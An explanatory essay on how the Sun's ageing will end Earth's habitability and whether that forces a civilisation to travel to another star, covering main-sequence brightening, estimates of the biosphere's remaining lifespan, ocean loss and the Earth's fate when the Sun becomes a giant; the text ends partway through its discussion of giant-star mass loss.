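# Must a civilisation leave its star? Stellar ageing, the limits of one planetary system, and interstellar travel

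## How stars age, and why that is said to force a civilisation to leave

Every star eventually runs out of fuel. A star like the Sun brightens slowly for about ten billion years, swells into a giant, sheds its outer layers and ends as a small, cooling remnant. Some astronomers have concluded that a civilisation that lasts long enough must at some point travel to another star, because its own will no longer support it. Ben Zuckerman, an astronomer at the University of California, Los Angeles, set out this argument from stellar evolution in 1985, in a text that also forms the chapter *Stellar Evolution* (1995). The argument bears on the Fermi paradox, the tension between the expectation that civilisations would have spread through the galaxy and the lack of any sign of them.

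The ageing of the Sun sets at least three possible end points for a civilisation that stays in the Solar System. The Earth's surface becomes too hot in about a billion years. The Sun leaves its present stable stage in about five billion years and goes through its giant stages until nearly eight billion years from now. The remnant it leaves behind will still be giving off some light ten billion years after that. Which of these counts as the end depends on what the civilisation needs and what it can build.

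### Why a star brightens

The Sun is a main-sequence star, meaning it fuses hydrogen into helium in its core. Gravity pulls its gas inwards and the pressure of the gas pushes back. That pressure depends on how hot the gas is and how many particles it contains, whatever their type.

Fusion reduces the number of particles in a star's core by turning four hydrogen nuclei into one helium nucleus. Electrons move freely in the hot core and add to the pressure, so they count too. In total, eight particles (four hydrogen nuclei and four electrons) become three (one helium nucleus and two electrons), while the mass stays almost the same. Astronomers track this change with the mean molecular weight, μ, which is the average mass per particle in units of the mass of a hydrogen atom. *Evolution of Stars During the Main Sequence* (2026) gives it as μ = 4/(5x + 3), where x is the share of the mass that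 is still hydrogen. This makes μ 1/2 for pure hydrogen and 4/3 for pure helium.

With fewer particles, the core cannot hold up the layers above it at its old temperature and density. It contracts and heats up until it can support them again, now denser and hotter. Fusion runs much faster at higher temperatures, which more than makes up for the hydrogen already used. Hotter gas also lets radiation through more easily, so energy escapes from the interior faster. Christensen-Dalsgaard (2020), in *Solar structure and evolution*, rates this second effect as the more important of the two. The star then settles at a higher luminosity, the total power that it radiates.

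In the simple scaling that Christensen-Dalsgaard uses, the luminosity of a star of given mass is proportional to the 7.5th power of μ. The Sun started on the main sequence at 0.70 of its present luminosity, so it has brightened by about 43 per cent. On that scaling, a rise of only about 5 per cent in the average μ would produce that increase.

Schröder and Smith (2008), in *Distant future of the Sun and Earth revisited*, estimate that the Sun is now brightening by 1 per cent every 110 million years. Segura, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Setting the Stage*, attribute most of the extra light to the Sun's growing surface, and Schröder and Smith's model shows the same. In that model, the Sun's radius at the start of the main sequence was 89 per cent of its present value, and the growth since then has by itself added 26 per cent to the luminosity. The surface has also warmed from 5,596 to 5,774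 kelvin, which adds another 13 per cent. By the end of the main sequence the surface will be slightly cooler than it is today, so growth in size will account for all of the remaining increase.

Left to itself, the Sun will go on brightening. *Some glimpses from helioseismology at the dynamics of the deep solar interior* (2015) calls the principle behind this "very robust", and the solar models that support it have passed independent checks against sound waves that travel through the Sun, neutrinos from its core, and star clusters of known age. The one real exception would be a star that lost a lot of mass, because luminosity depends so steeply on mass that such a star would not brighten. Astronomers once proposed that the young Sun had lost mass in this way, to explain why the early Earth was not frozen over. Segura and colleagues reply that a young Sun just 6 per cent heavier would have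 kept the Earth warm, but that it would have had to shed mass at several hundred times today's average rate, which does not fit what astronomers infer for younger Sun-like stars.

### What follows the main sequence

The Sun runs out of hydrogen at its centre when it is 9.5 to 10 billion years old, depending on the model, or about five billion years from now. Fusion then continues in a shell around a helium core. The core contracts and the layers outside the shell expand. Every model shows this, but Christensen-Dalsgaard writes that the reasons are "not entirely understood". The luminosity hardly changes at first, then rises as the Sun becomes a red giant. The last part of the rise is quick, and in Schröder and Smith's model the Sun's surface expands through the inner planetary system within five million years.

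At the top of this climb the core reaches about 80 million kelvin and helium begins to fuse into carbon. The helium is so dense that its pressure barely responds to heat, so the core cannot expand and cool as fusion speeds up. Fusion runs away in what is called the helium flash, and the core's output exceeds ten billion times the Sun's present luminosity for several hours. Almost none of this energy reaches the surface, because it goes into expanding the core. The star dims from more than 2,700 times the Sun's present luminosity to about 54 times, then fuses helium steadily in its core for some 130 million years.

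When the core's helium is gone, the star swells and brightens again, entering the asymptotic giant branch. Helium ignites repeatedly in a shell, and the star sheds most of what remains of its outer layers. This leaves a white dwarf, a hot, compact ball of carbon and oxygen with roughly half the Sun's present mass. It has no fusion and shines only by losing stored heat. According to Christensen-Dalsgaard, it starts at more than 100,000 kelvin and takes a further ten billion years to cool to 4,000 kelvin.

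The table gives the Sun's stages in Schröder and Smith's model, with luminosity, radius and mass in units of the Sun's present values.

| Stage | Age (billion years) | Time from now (billion years) | Luminosity | Radius | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of main sequence | 0 | −4.58 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Today | 4.58 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| End of main sequence | 10.0 | 5.4 | 1.84 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
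| Peak of red giant stage | 12.17 | 7.6 | 2,730 | 256 | 0.67 |
| Start of core helium burning | 12.17 | 7.6 | 54 | 11 | 0.67 |
| Peak of asymptotic giant branch | 12.30 | 7.7 | 2,090 | 149 | 0.55 |

The later rows are less certain than the earlier ones, mainly because nobody knows exactly how fast giants lose mass. When Schröder and Smith varied the rate within its margin of error, the mass lost by the peak of the red giant stage ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 of the Sun's mass, while the peak luminosity changed by only about 1 per cent.

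### How long a star lasts

A star's time on the main sequence depends mostly on its mass, and the rule for it comes from dividing the fuel by the rate of burning. Only about a tenth of a star's mass takes part in fusion during this stage, so the fuel supply is proportional to the mass, M. The rate of burning is the luminosity, L. With both in solar units, Christensen-Dalsgaard gives

lifetime ≈ 10 billion years × M / L.

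Across main-sequence stars as a whole, luminosity rises with roughly the 3.5th power of mass. Putting M^3.5 in place of L gives

lifetime ≈ 10 billion years × M^(−2.5).

Heavier stars have more fuel but die sooner. A star with twice the Sun's mass has twice the fuel but burns it about eleven times as fast, so it lasts less than two billion years. A star with half the Sun's mass lasts nearly sixty billion years.

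The exponent of 3.5 is an average, and the actual value varies with mass. *Interrelated Main-Sequence Mass-Luminosity, Mass-Radius and Mass-Effective Temperature Relations* (2018) fitted the measured masses and luminosities of 509 stars in six mass ranges. The exponent was 2.0 for the lightest stars (0.18 to 0.45 solar masses), 5.7 for stars between 0.72 and 1.05 solar masses, 4.3 for the next range up, and 2.9 for the heaviest. For a star of 0.8 solar masses, the general rule gives a lifetime of 17 billion years, while the steeper relation for its mass range gives about 29 billion. The general rule is good enough to tell which stars live longer, but predicting an actual date requires a model of the particular star.

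### The habitable zone

The habitable zone is the range of distances from a star at which a planet like the Earth can keep liquid water on its surface. Each edge corresponds to a fixed flux, the amount of starlight received per square metre. Oceans would not last inside the inner edge, and they would freeze beyond the outer edge. Light spreads out over a sphere as it travels, so the flux at distance d from a star of luminosity L is L/(4πd²). The distance at which the flux has a given value is therefore proportional to the square root of L. If a star becomes four times as luminous, its habitable zone moves twice as far out.

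Schröder and Smith start from a cautious estimate of today's habitable zone, 0.95 to 1.37 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun). By the end of the main sequence, the zone lies between 1.29 and 1.86 AU. At the peak of the red giant stage, it lies between about 49 and 71 AU, in the Kuiper Belt, the region of small icy bodies beyond Neptune. The Sun then dims, and by the square-root rule the zone moves back to between 7 and 10 AU, near the orbit of Saturn, before moving out again during the asymptotic giant branch.

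These edges are uncertain. Clouds may respond to stronger sunlight in ways that speed up or slow down the zone's movement, and Schröder and Smith warn that their figures are rough for this reason. Estimates of the outer edge also differ. *Can Life develop in the expanded habitable zones around Red Giant Stars?* notes that clouds of frozen carbon dioxide could warm a planet as far out as 2.4 AU today, which would put Mars (1.5 AU) inside the zone already. On the cautious estimate, Mars enters only when the Sun is about 23 per cent brighter, more than two billion years from now. By then the Earth will have been too hot for over a billion years, with no planet in the zone during that time. A planet in the zone also needs a suitable atmosphere to be habitable, and Mars has a very thin one.

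### Three dates that are easy to confuse

People who speak of the death of the Sun as a deadline can mean quite different events.

A home planet's surface can become uninhabitable well before its star leaves the main sequence, as the Earth's will in about a billion years. Whether the Sun will swallow the Earth once it becomes a giant is a separate question, which astronomers still dispute. Schröder and Smith concluded that it will. Esseldeurs, Mathis and Decin (2026), in *The fate of Earth during the Sun's giant phases*, used a newer treatment of the tides that the Earth raises on the Sun and found that the planet probably escapes. Either way, the Earth's surface will have been uninhabitable for more than six billion years by then.

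Another date is when every place in the system becomes uninhabitable. This is usually placed in the Sun's giant stages, but it depends on what the civilisation needs as well as on physics. A civilisation that needs a planet with natural oceans may have nowhere to go once the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If it can live in habitats it builds, it needs only energy, raw materials and a suitable distance from the Sun, which it can adjust as the Sun changes. The system could then remain habitable for billions of years longer, possibly throughout the giant stages.

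The last is the end of the star's supply of energy. The Sun's fusion will stop a little under eight billion years from now, but the white dwarf it leaves behind will fade gradually. How long the white dwarf can meet a civilisation's needs depends on how much power the civilisation uses.

The literature does not always distinguish between these deadlines. Hansen and Zuckerman (2021), in *Minimal conditions for survival of technological civilizations*, use the billion years for which the Earth's surface will remain habitable. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) treats the red giant stage as the fundamental challenge for any civilisation around a Sun-like star. *The Fermi paradox* (2022), which models how civilisations might multiply in the galaxy, uses the Sun's whole main-sequence lifetime of ten billion years. The longest of these periods is ten times the shortest, so any claim that a civilisation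 "must" leave by a certain time depends on which event the author means.

### The argument, premise by premise

With the astronomy in place, the argument from stellar evolution can run as follows.

1. The home planet becomes uninhabitable as its star ages.
2. Nothing else in the same system will serve, and no engineering within the system can repair the loss.
3. The civilisation lasts until then.
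4. The civilisation is able to travel to another star.

Therefore it moves to another star. Discussions of the Fermi paradox usually add a further step:

5. Having moved, the civilisation goes on to spread through the galaxy.

The argument is attractive because it answers a common explanation for why we see no sign of other civilisations, which is that interstellar travel is too difficult or expensive to bother with. Expense is a good reason to skip an optional trip, but a much weaker one when the alternative is extinction. Hansen and Zuckerman also stress that stellar evolution is slow, so the danger would be obvious long before it arrived.

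The premise about the home planet is the firmest, since it rests on the same physics as main-sequence brightening. The premise that nothing else in the system will serve is far less certain. Hansen and Zuckerman acknowledge that a civilisation could move outwards as the star swells and inwards again as it fades, but they set this option aside because it requires several rounds of adjustment. That makes staying inconvenient, but it does not show that staying is harder than crossing interstellar space, and a civilisation with hundreds of millions of years between adjustments might not find it harder. There are also more ambitious ways to stay. *The Beginning and the End* discusses star lifting, the removal of mass from a star to slow its fusion and lengthen its life, and *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) is a study of how the Earth itself might remain livable.

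Nobody has evidence that civilisations last a billion years, and some authors think the evidence points the other way. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) argues that, if life and technology arise readily on suitable planets, the lack of contact implies that technological civilisations typically survive no more than about 5,000 years. Such a civilisation would almost never last until its star's ageing threatened it. The figure depends heavily on that assumption, and the paper acknowledges that lifespans could be much longer if life or intelligence is rare. The limit also applies only to the typical civilisation, and a single unusually long-lived one would be enough to raise the question of leaving.

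A civilisation's lifespan also affects whether its star's ageing forces it to leave. One that lasts a million years, on a planet with a billion habitable years left, ends long before the planet becomes uninhabitable. If such civilisations arise at random times during that billion years, only about one in a thousand still exists at the end of it.

Hansen and Zuckerman acknowledge that a voyage to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun at 4.2 light years, is well beyond present human technology and biology. Both could improve over a billion years, and the distance could change as stars drift past one another. But a civilisation able to leave might choose not to. *The Fermi paradox* explicitly assumes that advanced civilisations will aim to survive the loss of their star. Without some such assumption, the conclusion does not quite follow from the four premises.

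A dying star gives a civilisation a reason to move to another system, but no reason to spread, which would require founding new homes faster than it loses old ones. *The Fermi paradox* supposes that each civilisation founds at least a few colonies in ten billion years, while treating the behaviour of civilisations as essentially unknown. Hansen and Zuckerman consider the opposite limit, in which a civilisation makes only the moves it needs to survive. There is then no wave of expansion, and the absence of visitors on Earth is much weaker evidence about how many civilisations exist.

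## The Earth under a brightening Sun

Scientists have worked out when the first premise of the argument comes true more carefully for the Earth than for any other planet. The usual answer is the billion years quoted so far, but several recent estimates are nearly twice as long. The estimates differ partly because researchers define the end differently, as the death of land plants, the loss of oxygen from the air, or the loss of the oceans. Researchers also disagree about how the climate will respond to stronger sunlight.

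### How much brighter the Sun will get

A short formula by the astrophysicist Douglas Gough gives the Sun's output at any age on the main sequence. Feulner (2012), in *The faint young Sun problem*, writes it, with luminosity in units of today's value, as

L = 1 / [1 + 0.4 × (1 − t/4.57)],

where t is the Sun's age in billions of years and 4.57 is its present age.

In one billion years, t will be 5.57. Then t/4.57 is 1.219, the part in square brackets is 0.912, and L is 1.096. The Sun will therefore be about 10 per cent brighter than it is now. In 1.8 billion years, t will be 6.37, the part in square brackets is 0.842, and L is 1.187, so the Sun will be about 19 per cent brighter than it is now.

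Cancelling the increase would mean blocking a share of the sunlight equal to 1 − 1/L, where L is the Sun's luminosity relative to today's. This share is 8.8 per cent in one billion years and 15.8 per cent in 1.8 billion. It is smaller than the percentage increase in sunlight because it is measured against the brighter Sun. On Gough's formula, it grows steadily by 8.75 percentage points every billion years.

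Gough adjusted the constant 0.4 to match computer models of the Sun, and in *Some glimpses from helioseismology at the dynamics of the deep solar interior* he calls the result a "physically motivated interpolation formula". Feulner finds that it agrees very well with a detailed model of the Sun's past, except for the first 200 million years. It runs a little high for the distant future. When the Sun is eight billion years old, the formula gives 1.43 times the present luminosity, while the standard model of Bahcall, Pinsonneault and Basu, in *Solar Models*, gives 1.36. The two agree at the present day by construction, so the gap matters little over the next two billion years.

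### The carbonate-silicate cycle

How much a brighter Sun warms the Earth's surface depends partly on carbon dioxide, a greenhouse gas whose level in the air also changes. Over long periods, a loop called the carbonate-silicate cycle controls that level.

Volcanoes release carbon dioxide. Rain dissolves some of it and becomes slightly acidic, and the acid breaks down silicate rocks, which make up most of the Earth's crust. This process, called weathering, produces calcium and bicarbonate ions that rivers carry to the sea. Marine organisms build the ions into calcium carbonate shells, which pile up on the seabed until the movement of the Earth's plates drags them down into the mantle. There, heat and pressure turn the carbonate back into silicate, and volcanoes return the carbon dioxide to the air. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) puts the timescale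 on which this cycle regulates atmospheric carbon dioxide at about half a million years.

The carbonate-silicate cycle acts as a thermostat because weathering speeds up in a warmer climate. Faster weathering removes more carbon dioxide, which weakens the greenhouse effect and cools the planet. Over millions of years, weathering removes the gas about as fast as volcanoes supply it. Under a brighter Sun it can do that with less carbon dioxide in the air, so the level tends to fall.

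A brightening Sun can kill plants in two ways, depending on how strongly weathering responds to temperature. If the response is strong, weathering keeps the planet cool but removes so much carbon dioxide from the air that plants can no longer grow. If the response is weak, the carbon dioxide stays in the air and the planet heats up until plants can no longer survive.

Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, express the rate of weathering, W, as

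W/W₀ = exp[(T − T₀)/Tₑ] × (p/p₀)^β.

Here T is the average surface temperature, p is the amount of carbon dioxide in the soil, and the zeros mark reference values close to today's. Tₑ is the warming that multiplies weathering by about 2.7, so a small Tₑ means a sensitive thermostat. The exponent β measures how strongly weathering responds to carbon dioxide. If volcanoes keep up their present output, W must equal W₀, and then

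p/p₀ = exp[−(T − T₀)/(β × Tₑ)].

For a given warming, the product β × Tₑ alone determines how far soil carbon dioxide must fall before the cycle balances. It is 3.4 degrees with the values in *The life span of the biosphere revisited* (Caldeira and Kasting, 1992) and 12.7 degrees with those in Graham and colleagues' main example. If the Earth warms by 5 degrees, soil carbon dioxide must fall to 23 per cent of its reference level with the older values, but only to 67 per cent with the newer ones.

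### From 100 million years to 1.86 billion

Lovelock and Whitfield made the first estimate in *Life span of the biosphere* (1982). They argued that carbon dioxide was already close to its lower limit and that life would soon, in geological terms, lose its protection against the brightening Sun. Their simple model took only 100 million years to reach 150 parts per million (ppm), the level at which they assumed the biosphere fails. Burning fossil fuels has raised the level above 400 ppm, but a thermostat that responds within half a million years will remove the excess long before then. A 1993 article in the science magazine Discover called the human contribution "a mere blip on the geologic time scale".

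The threshold of 150 ppm applies to plants that use C3 photosynthesis, the most common kind. Other plants, including maize and sugar cane, use C4 photosynthesis, which works at much lower carbon dioxide levels because it concentrates the gas around the enzyme that captures it. Caldeira and Kasting therefore lowered the limit to 10 ppm. They also improved the treatment of the greenhouse effect and of the way living things speed up weathering. In their model, plants starved after 0.9 billion years. If carbon dioxide did not run out, they overheated after 1.5 billion years, when the average surface temperature passed 50 °C. The range "0.9 to 1.5 billion years" therefore gives the times of death from two different causes.

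Graham and colleagues revised Tₑ. Most earlier studies had used Caldeira and Kasting's value of 13.7 degrees, but most of the recent evidence Graham and colleagues reviewed, from past climates, field observations and laboratory work, supports a value of 30 to 40 degrees. They also lowered the carbon dioxide limit for C4 plants to 2.9 ppm and raised the heat limit to 65 °C.

The new heat limit is the less certain of the two. A Death Valley plant, *Tidestromia oblongifolia*, photosynthesises fastest at 47 °C and is still close to its peak rate at 50 °C, which is good evidence that the old limit was too low. But the 65 °C figure comes from a grass that lives on hot volcanic ground. With the help of a virus-infected fungus, it stayed healthy for weeks while its roots spent ten hours a day at that temperature. This does not show that plants could live in a climate where 65 °C is the average. However,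 the poles and high mountains would be cooler than the average, so some plants could survive there after the global average passed the limit.

With the weaker thermostat, the fall in carbon dioxide can reverse. Roots and soil fungi give off carbon dioxide, which keeps the level in the soil about ten times as high as in the air and speeds up weathering. As carbon dioxide declines and plants grow less, the soil loses this surplus, weathering slows, and volcanic carbon dioxide can build up again. In Graham and colleagues' main example, C3 plants die out after 0.8 billion years. Carbon dioxide stops falling at around 1.1 billion years and then rises for several hundred million years. C4 plants die from overheating after 1.8 billion years, not from a lack of carbon dioxide.

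With Caldeira and Kasting's weathering values, plants in the same model starve of carbon dioxide after 1.3 billion years under the new carbon dioxide limit, or 0.9 billion under the old one. Changing the weathering values alone moves the date from 0.9 to 1.8 billion years, so the longer estimate depends mostly on rock chemistry. Graham and colleagues estimate that plants will last 1.6 to 1.86 billion years if overheating kills them, but their model gives anything from 0.55 to 1.86 billion over the full range of plausible weathering values. They concede that one recent study of weathered clays points to weathering that depends strongly on temperature, with Tₑ near 12 degrees, and that they cannot rule out starvation.

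Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, tested two simplifications in the 2024 model. That model left out the weathering of basalt on the ocean floor, which may respond to temperature more sharply than weathering on land. When they added a strong seafloor response, the late recovery in carbon dioxide disappeared and plants starved after about 1.5 billion years, about 300 million years earlier than without it. Adding a weak response made almost no difference.

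The earlier model also assumed that volcanoes release carbon dioxide at a constant rate. Zhu and colleagues let the rate vary randomly, running 10,000 simulations for each of six settings, all with strong seafloor weathering. With small fluctuations, 0.6 per cent of the simulated biospheres were dead within 0.8 billion years. With fluctuations ten times as large, 84 per cent were. The claim in the paper's title depends on the small fluctuations being realistic, and the paper's evidence for that is mixed. Fluctuations three times as large match reconstructions of past volcanic activity better, and they also end a sizeable share of runs early. The method may be partly responsible, because at the larger settings the simulated carbon dioxide supply often drops almost to zero. Zhu and colleagues suggest that later models should prevent this.

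### Haqq-Misra and Wolf's three-dimensional model

Most of these estimates come from climate models that treat the Earth as a single point or as a row of latitude bands. Haqq-Misra and Wolf used a three-dimensional model, which simulates winds, clouds, rain and ice across the globe and at different heights. The simpler models mostly warmed more than theirs for the same increase in sunlight, so earlier studies may have dated the Earth's overheating too early.

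Each of the model's 29 runs combined a strength of sunlight, from today's to 20 per cent more, with an amount of carbon dioxide, from 400 ppm down to zero, and continued until the simulated climate settled. The model did not simulate weathering, but some of the runs correspond to its two extremes. In the weak case carbon dioxide stays at 400 ppm for ever, and in the strong case it falls by exactly enough to keep the average temperature at about 15 °C.

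| Time from now (billion years) | Sunlight (today = 1) | Temperature if carbon dioxide stays at 400 ppm | Carbon dioxide that keeps the Earth near 15 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 15 °C | 400 ppm |
| 0.5 | 1.044 | 23 °C | 135 ppm |
| 1.0 | 1.091 | 28 °C | 34 ppm |
| 1.5 | 1.143 | 36 °C | 6 ppm |
| 2.0 | 1.20 | 75 °C | 0.45 ppm |

In the weak case, the Earth passes 50 °C after 1.68 billion years and 65 °C after 1.87 billion. In the strong case, carbon dioxide falls to the traditional limit of 10 ppm after 1.35 billion years, to Graham and colleagues' limit of 2.9 ppm after 1.64 billion, and to 1 ppm after 1.84 billion.

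The last of these limits is Haqq-Misra and Wolf's own. Cacti, agaves and some other plants use a third kind of photosynthesis, called CAM, in which they take in carbon dioxide at night and store it as acid. Some also recycle the carbon dioxide they breathe out. Many water plants can use dissolved bicarbonate, which strong weathering would supply in plenty. Both groups might survive below the C4 limit, but nobody has measured CAM plants' response well enough to model it. Haqq-Misra and Wolf call their choice of 1 ppm tentative, and the figure of 1.84 billion years depends on it.

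The dates are also less exact than two decimal places suggest. Drawing straight lines between runs half a billion years apart reproduces all five (with carbon dioxide on a logarithmic scale). Between 1.5 and 2.0 billion years, the average temperature in the weak case climbs by 39 degrees, and if most of that climb is sudden, the heat limits could be reached well before or after the stated dates. An earlier version of the same model gives some reason to expect a jump. In *The evolution of habitable climates under the brightening sun*, Wolf and Toon (2015) found that it warmed abruptly at 12.5 per cent more sunlight, where the average temperature reached 59 °C. The current version reaches only 36 °C with 14.3 per cent more. Haqq-Misra and Wolf list changes to the model that might explain such differences, including a new treatment of radiation, but do not identify which is responsible.

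All of this concerns plants that get no technological help. Haqq-Misra and Wolf briefly discuss how a civilisation might intervene, with reflective particles or sunshades, a wider orbit for the Earth, or star lifting. They suggest that these measures could sustain the biosphere, perhaps past the end of the Sun's main sequence, but they do no calculations for any of them. They also speculate that plants could adapt to life at high altitude and eventually in space, and they propose as the default expectation that "life will survive at least as long as Earth". This goes far beyond their model runs, which stop at two billion years.

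### When the oxygen goes

Animals could be threatened before the last plants are. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, modelled the cycles of carbon, oxygen, phosphorus and sulphur together. They ran about 400,000 simulations from 600 million years ago with randomly chosen settings, kept the 4,787 that roughly reproduced the present air, temperature and seawater, and continued those into the future.

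Oxygen stayed above 1 per cent of its present level for another 1.08 billion years on average, with a standard deviation of 0.14 billion. A threshold of 10 per cent gave almost the same result, 1.05 billion years, because oxygen collapses quickly once the collapse begins. It then falls to less than a millionth of its present level, while methane rises sharply and may fill the air with an organic haze. Even at the 10 per cent threshold, the air would contain only about 2 per cent oxygen, too little for people to breathe.

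In the model, oxygen falls mainly because heat and a shortage of carbon dioxide reduce photosynthesis, which produces the oxygen. Removing land plants altogether shifted the average date only to 1.04 billion years from now. When Ozaki and Reinhard kept the Sun's brightness constant, the long-term fall in oxygen disappeared.

This forecast has the same weakness as the older estimates for plants. According to Graham and colleagues' comparison, Ozaki and Reinhard assumed a Tₑ of 8 to 22 degrees, which makes weathering fairly sensitive to temperature. If weathering responds to temperature as weakly as much of the recent evidence suggests, carbon dioxide will stay higher for longer, and oxygen may well last longer too.

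### When the oceans go

A planet can lose its oceans in two ways. The first is a moist greenhouse. On Earth today, a cold layer high in the atmosphere freezes out most water vapour before it can rise further. In a hot enough climate, this cold trap fails and more water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere, where sunlight splits it and the hydrogen escapes to space.

A runaway greenhouse happens much faster. A planet loses heat as infrared radiation, which water vapour absorbs. Once the air holds enough vapour, only its upper layers can radiate to space. A saturated atmosphere cannot emit more than about 282 watts per square metre, however hot the surface becomes. If the planet absorbs more sunlight than that, it keeps heating until the oceans have evaporated.

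The earliest date for either comes from Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013), in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*. They found that the limit is higher than one-dimensional models had implied, because dry air sinking over the subtropics lets more heat out. In their three-dimensional model, the runaway begins when average sunlight reaches 375 watts per square metre, 10 per cent more than today's 341. Haqq-Misra and Wolf convert that increase to a date about 1.1 billion years from now.

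In Caldeira and Kasting's simpler model, a moist greenhouse begins in about 1.5 billion years and all surface water is gone in about 2.5 billion. Wolf and Toon found no runaway greenhouse with up to 21 per cent more sunlight, a level the Sun will reach in 2.19 billion years. However, significant loss of water to space began at 19 per cent and might empty the oceans before a runaway could start.

The two three-dimensional models disagree partly about the upper atmosphere. Leconte and colleagues found that it stays too cold and dry for much water to escape before the runaway begins. *Stratospheric Temperatures and Water Loss from Moist Greenhouse Atmospheres of Earth-like Planets* (2015) points out that Wolf and Toon obtained much warmer upper air, up to about 210 kelvin, with correspondingly more water in it, at high surface temperatures. It concludes that Leconte and colleagues' result does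 not hold in general. The models also differ on surface temperature. With 10 per cent more sunlight, Earth averages about 62 °C in Leconte and colleagues' model and 34 °C in a 2018 study by Wolf and others.

The loss of oxygen could delay the loss of the oceans. Ozone forms from oxygen and warms the upper atmosphere, so without it the cold trap should work better, as *The Oxygen Valve on Hydrogen Escape Since the Great Oxidation Event* (2025) argues. *Climate sensitivity to ozone and its relevance on the habitability* (2019) estimates that an Earth without ozone would stay habitable 770 million years longer than Wolf and Toon predicted. It treats the abrupt warming they predicted, 1.3 billion years from now, as the end of habitability, so the extension moves that end to about 2.1 billion years from now.

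Whether the Earth keeps its oceans also depends on carbon dioxide. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's model, an Earth receiving 20 per cent more sunlight could lose all its oceans over about three billion years with 400 ppm of carbon dioxide, but would probably keep them with 180 ppm. A strong thermostat could therefore starve the land plants of carbon dioxide and still protect the oceans for much longer.

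### Why people still say one billion years

Haqq-Misra and Wolf describe Caldeira and Kasting's 1992 account as "the prevailing paradigm among astrobiologists". Ten later estimates in Graham and colleagues' list, published between 1999 and 2023, all fall between 0.5 and 1.3 billion years. These ten results are not independent, because many of the studies reused Caldeira and Kasting's climate model or a relative of it, and seven of the ten assumed the same Tₑ of 13.7 degrees or a value close to it.

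The longer estimates date only from 2024 and are just beginning to reach the press, as in Wild (2026), *Study suggests life on Earth has around 1.8 billion years left*.

One billion years is also close to two dates from outside the plant models, Ozaki and Reinhard's for the loss of oxygen and Leconte and colleagues' for a runaway greenhouse. It works well as an early date for the first serious failure of an unmanaged Earth, with about two billion years as a late one.

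### A planet that somebody manages

These dates apply to a biosphere left to itself, and a civilisation that can control its air and sunlight faces a different problem. Carbon dioxide starvation would be the easiest of these threats to prevent. Suppose a civilisation one billion years from now wanted to hold the gas at 400 ppm, which in Haqq-Misra and Wolf's model means an average temperature of 28 °C. With Caldeira and Kasting's strong weathering, rocks would remove carbon dioxide about 2.6 times as fast as today. Volcanoes supply roughly 330 million tonnes a year, so the civilisation would have to add some 530 million tonnes a year, less than 2 per cent of what people now emit by burning fossil fuels. It could get the gas by heating limestone, as cement works already do.

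Adding carbon dioxide makes the heat worse, however, and two billion years from now 400 ppm would heat the Earth to 75 °C. A civilisation could then choose a lower level. In one of Haqq-Misra and Wolf's runs, with 20 per cent more sunlight, 11 ppm and no sunshade, the average temperature is 27 °C, about as warm as the tropics today. But harvests would be poor. By Graham and colleagues' formula for C4 plants, maize at 11 ppm would grow at about 6 per cent of its full rate, so farmers would need greenhouses with added carbon dioxide. The civilisation might also have to make its own oxygen.

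Dimming the sunlight would directly prevent the extra heating. By Gough's formula, blocking 8.8 per cent of it one billion years from now, and 15.8 per cent 1.8 billion years from now, would keep the total at today's level. Carbon dioxide would then fall only as fast as the cooling of the planet's interior reduced the supply from volcanoes. In Zhu and colleagues' model, that decline shortens the time land plants can survive on Earth by at most 100 million years.

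## The Sun as a red giant and a white dwarf

The Sun will go on shining for billions of years after the Earth's surface becomes uninhabitable, and the Solar System will still contain other planets, dozens of large moons and a great deal of raw material. Stellar evolution would force a civilisation to leave only if it could not survive on these resources. That depends on where it could live while the Sun is a red giant, and then on what it could do with the white dwarf that remains.

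### Will the Sun swallow the Earth?

Two effects compete for the Earth's orbit. A giant star sheds gas, which weakens its gravity and lets its planets drift outwards. If nothing else acted on the Earth, its angular momentum would stay constant and the radius of its orbit would be

r = 1 AU × (Sun's present mass / Sun's mass at the time).

In Schröder and Smith's model, the Sun has 66.8% of its present mass at the peak of the red giant stage. The Earth would then be 1.50 AU from the Sun's centre, and the Sun's surface would reach only 1.2 AU.

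Tides, by contrast, shrink the Earth's orbit. The Earth's gravity raises a slight bulge on the Sun. By then the Sun will take thousands of years to turn once, so the Earth runs ahead of the bulge, which pulls it backwards, and it loses angular momentum. This drag depends on the sixth power of the ratio of the Sun's radius to the Earth's distance, so it hardly matters until the Sun's surface comes close, and then it grows very fast.

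Schröder and Smith found that, near the Sun's peak size as a red giant, the drag would use up the Earth's angular momentum in about 2.6 million years. Losing a tenth of it is enough to drop the planet into the Sun. In their calculation the Sun swallows the Earth 7.59 billion years from now, half a million years before the peak, with another 0.25 AU still to grow. It swallows Mercury 3.8 million years before the Earth, and Venus 1.0 million years before. Even when they combined the highest plausible rate of mass loss with half the tidal friction, the Sun engulfed the Earth 80,000 years before the peak. A planet would have to start at least 1.15 AU from the Sun to survive.

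Esseldeurs and colleagues reached the opposite result mainly by changing the friction. Friction in the churning gas of the Sun's outer layers turns tidal energy into heat, and it is stronger for a slow tide than for a fast one. The tide that the Earth raises on the giant Sun falls at the changeover between slow and fast, where the old and new formulas can differ by a factor of ten. The new formula, which comes from computer simulations of churning gas, gives weaker friction, and with it the Earth survives both giant stages. When they put an older formula into the same solar model, the Earth came out of the red giant stage on a tighter orbit and the Sun engulfed it on the asymptotic giant branch. The simulations are far from the conditions in a real star, however. They reach a Rayleigh number, a measure of how hard heat drives the churning, of about 1,000, while the present Sun's is at least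 10²¹.

The Earth's survival also depends on how quickly the Sun sheds gas on the asymptotic giant branch. Esseldeurs and colleagues describe this rate with a constant, η, that scales a standard formula for mass loss. Published values range from 0.01 to 1. At an η of 0.04 or above, the Earth survives. At 0.02 or 0.03, the Sun swells slightly too far during a thermal pulse, a burst of helium fusion that lasts a few hundred years, and the outcome is unclear. At 0.01, the Sun probably engulfs the planet.

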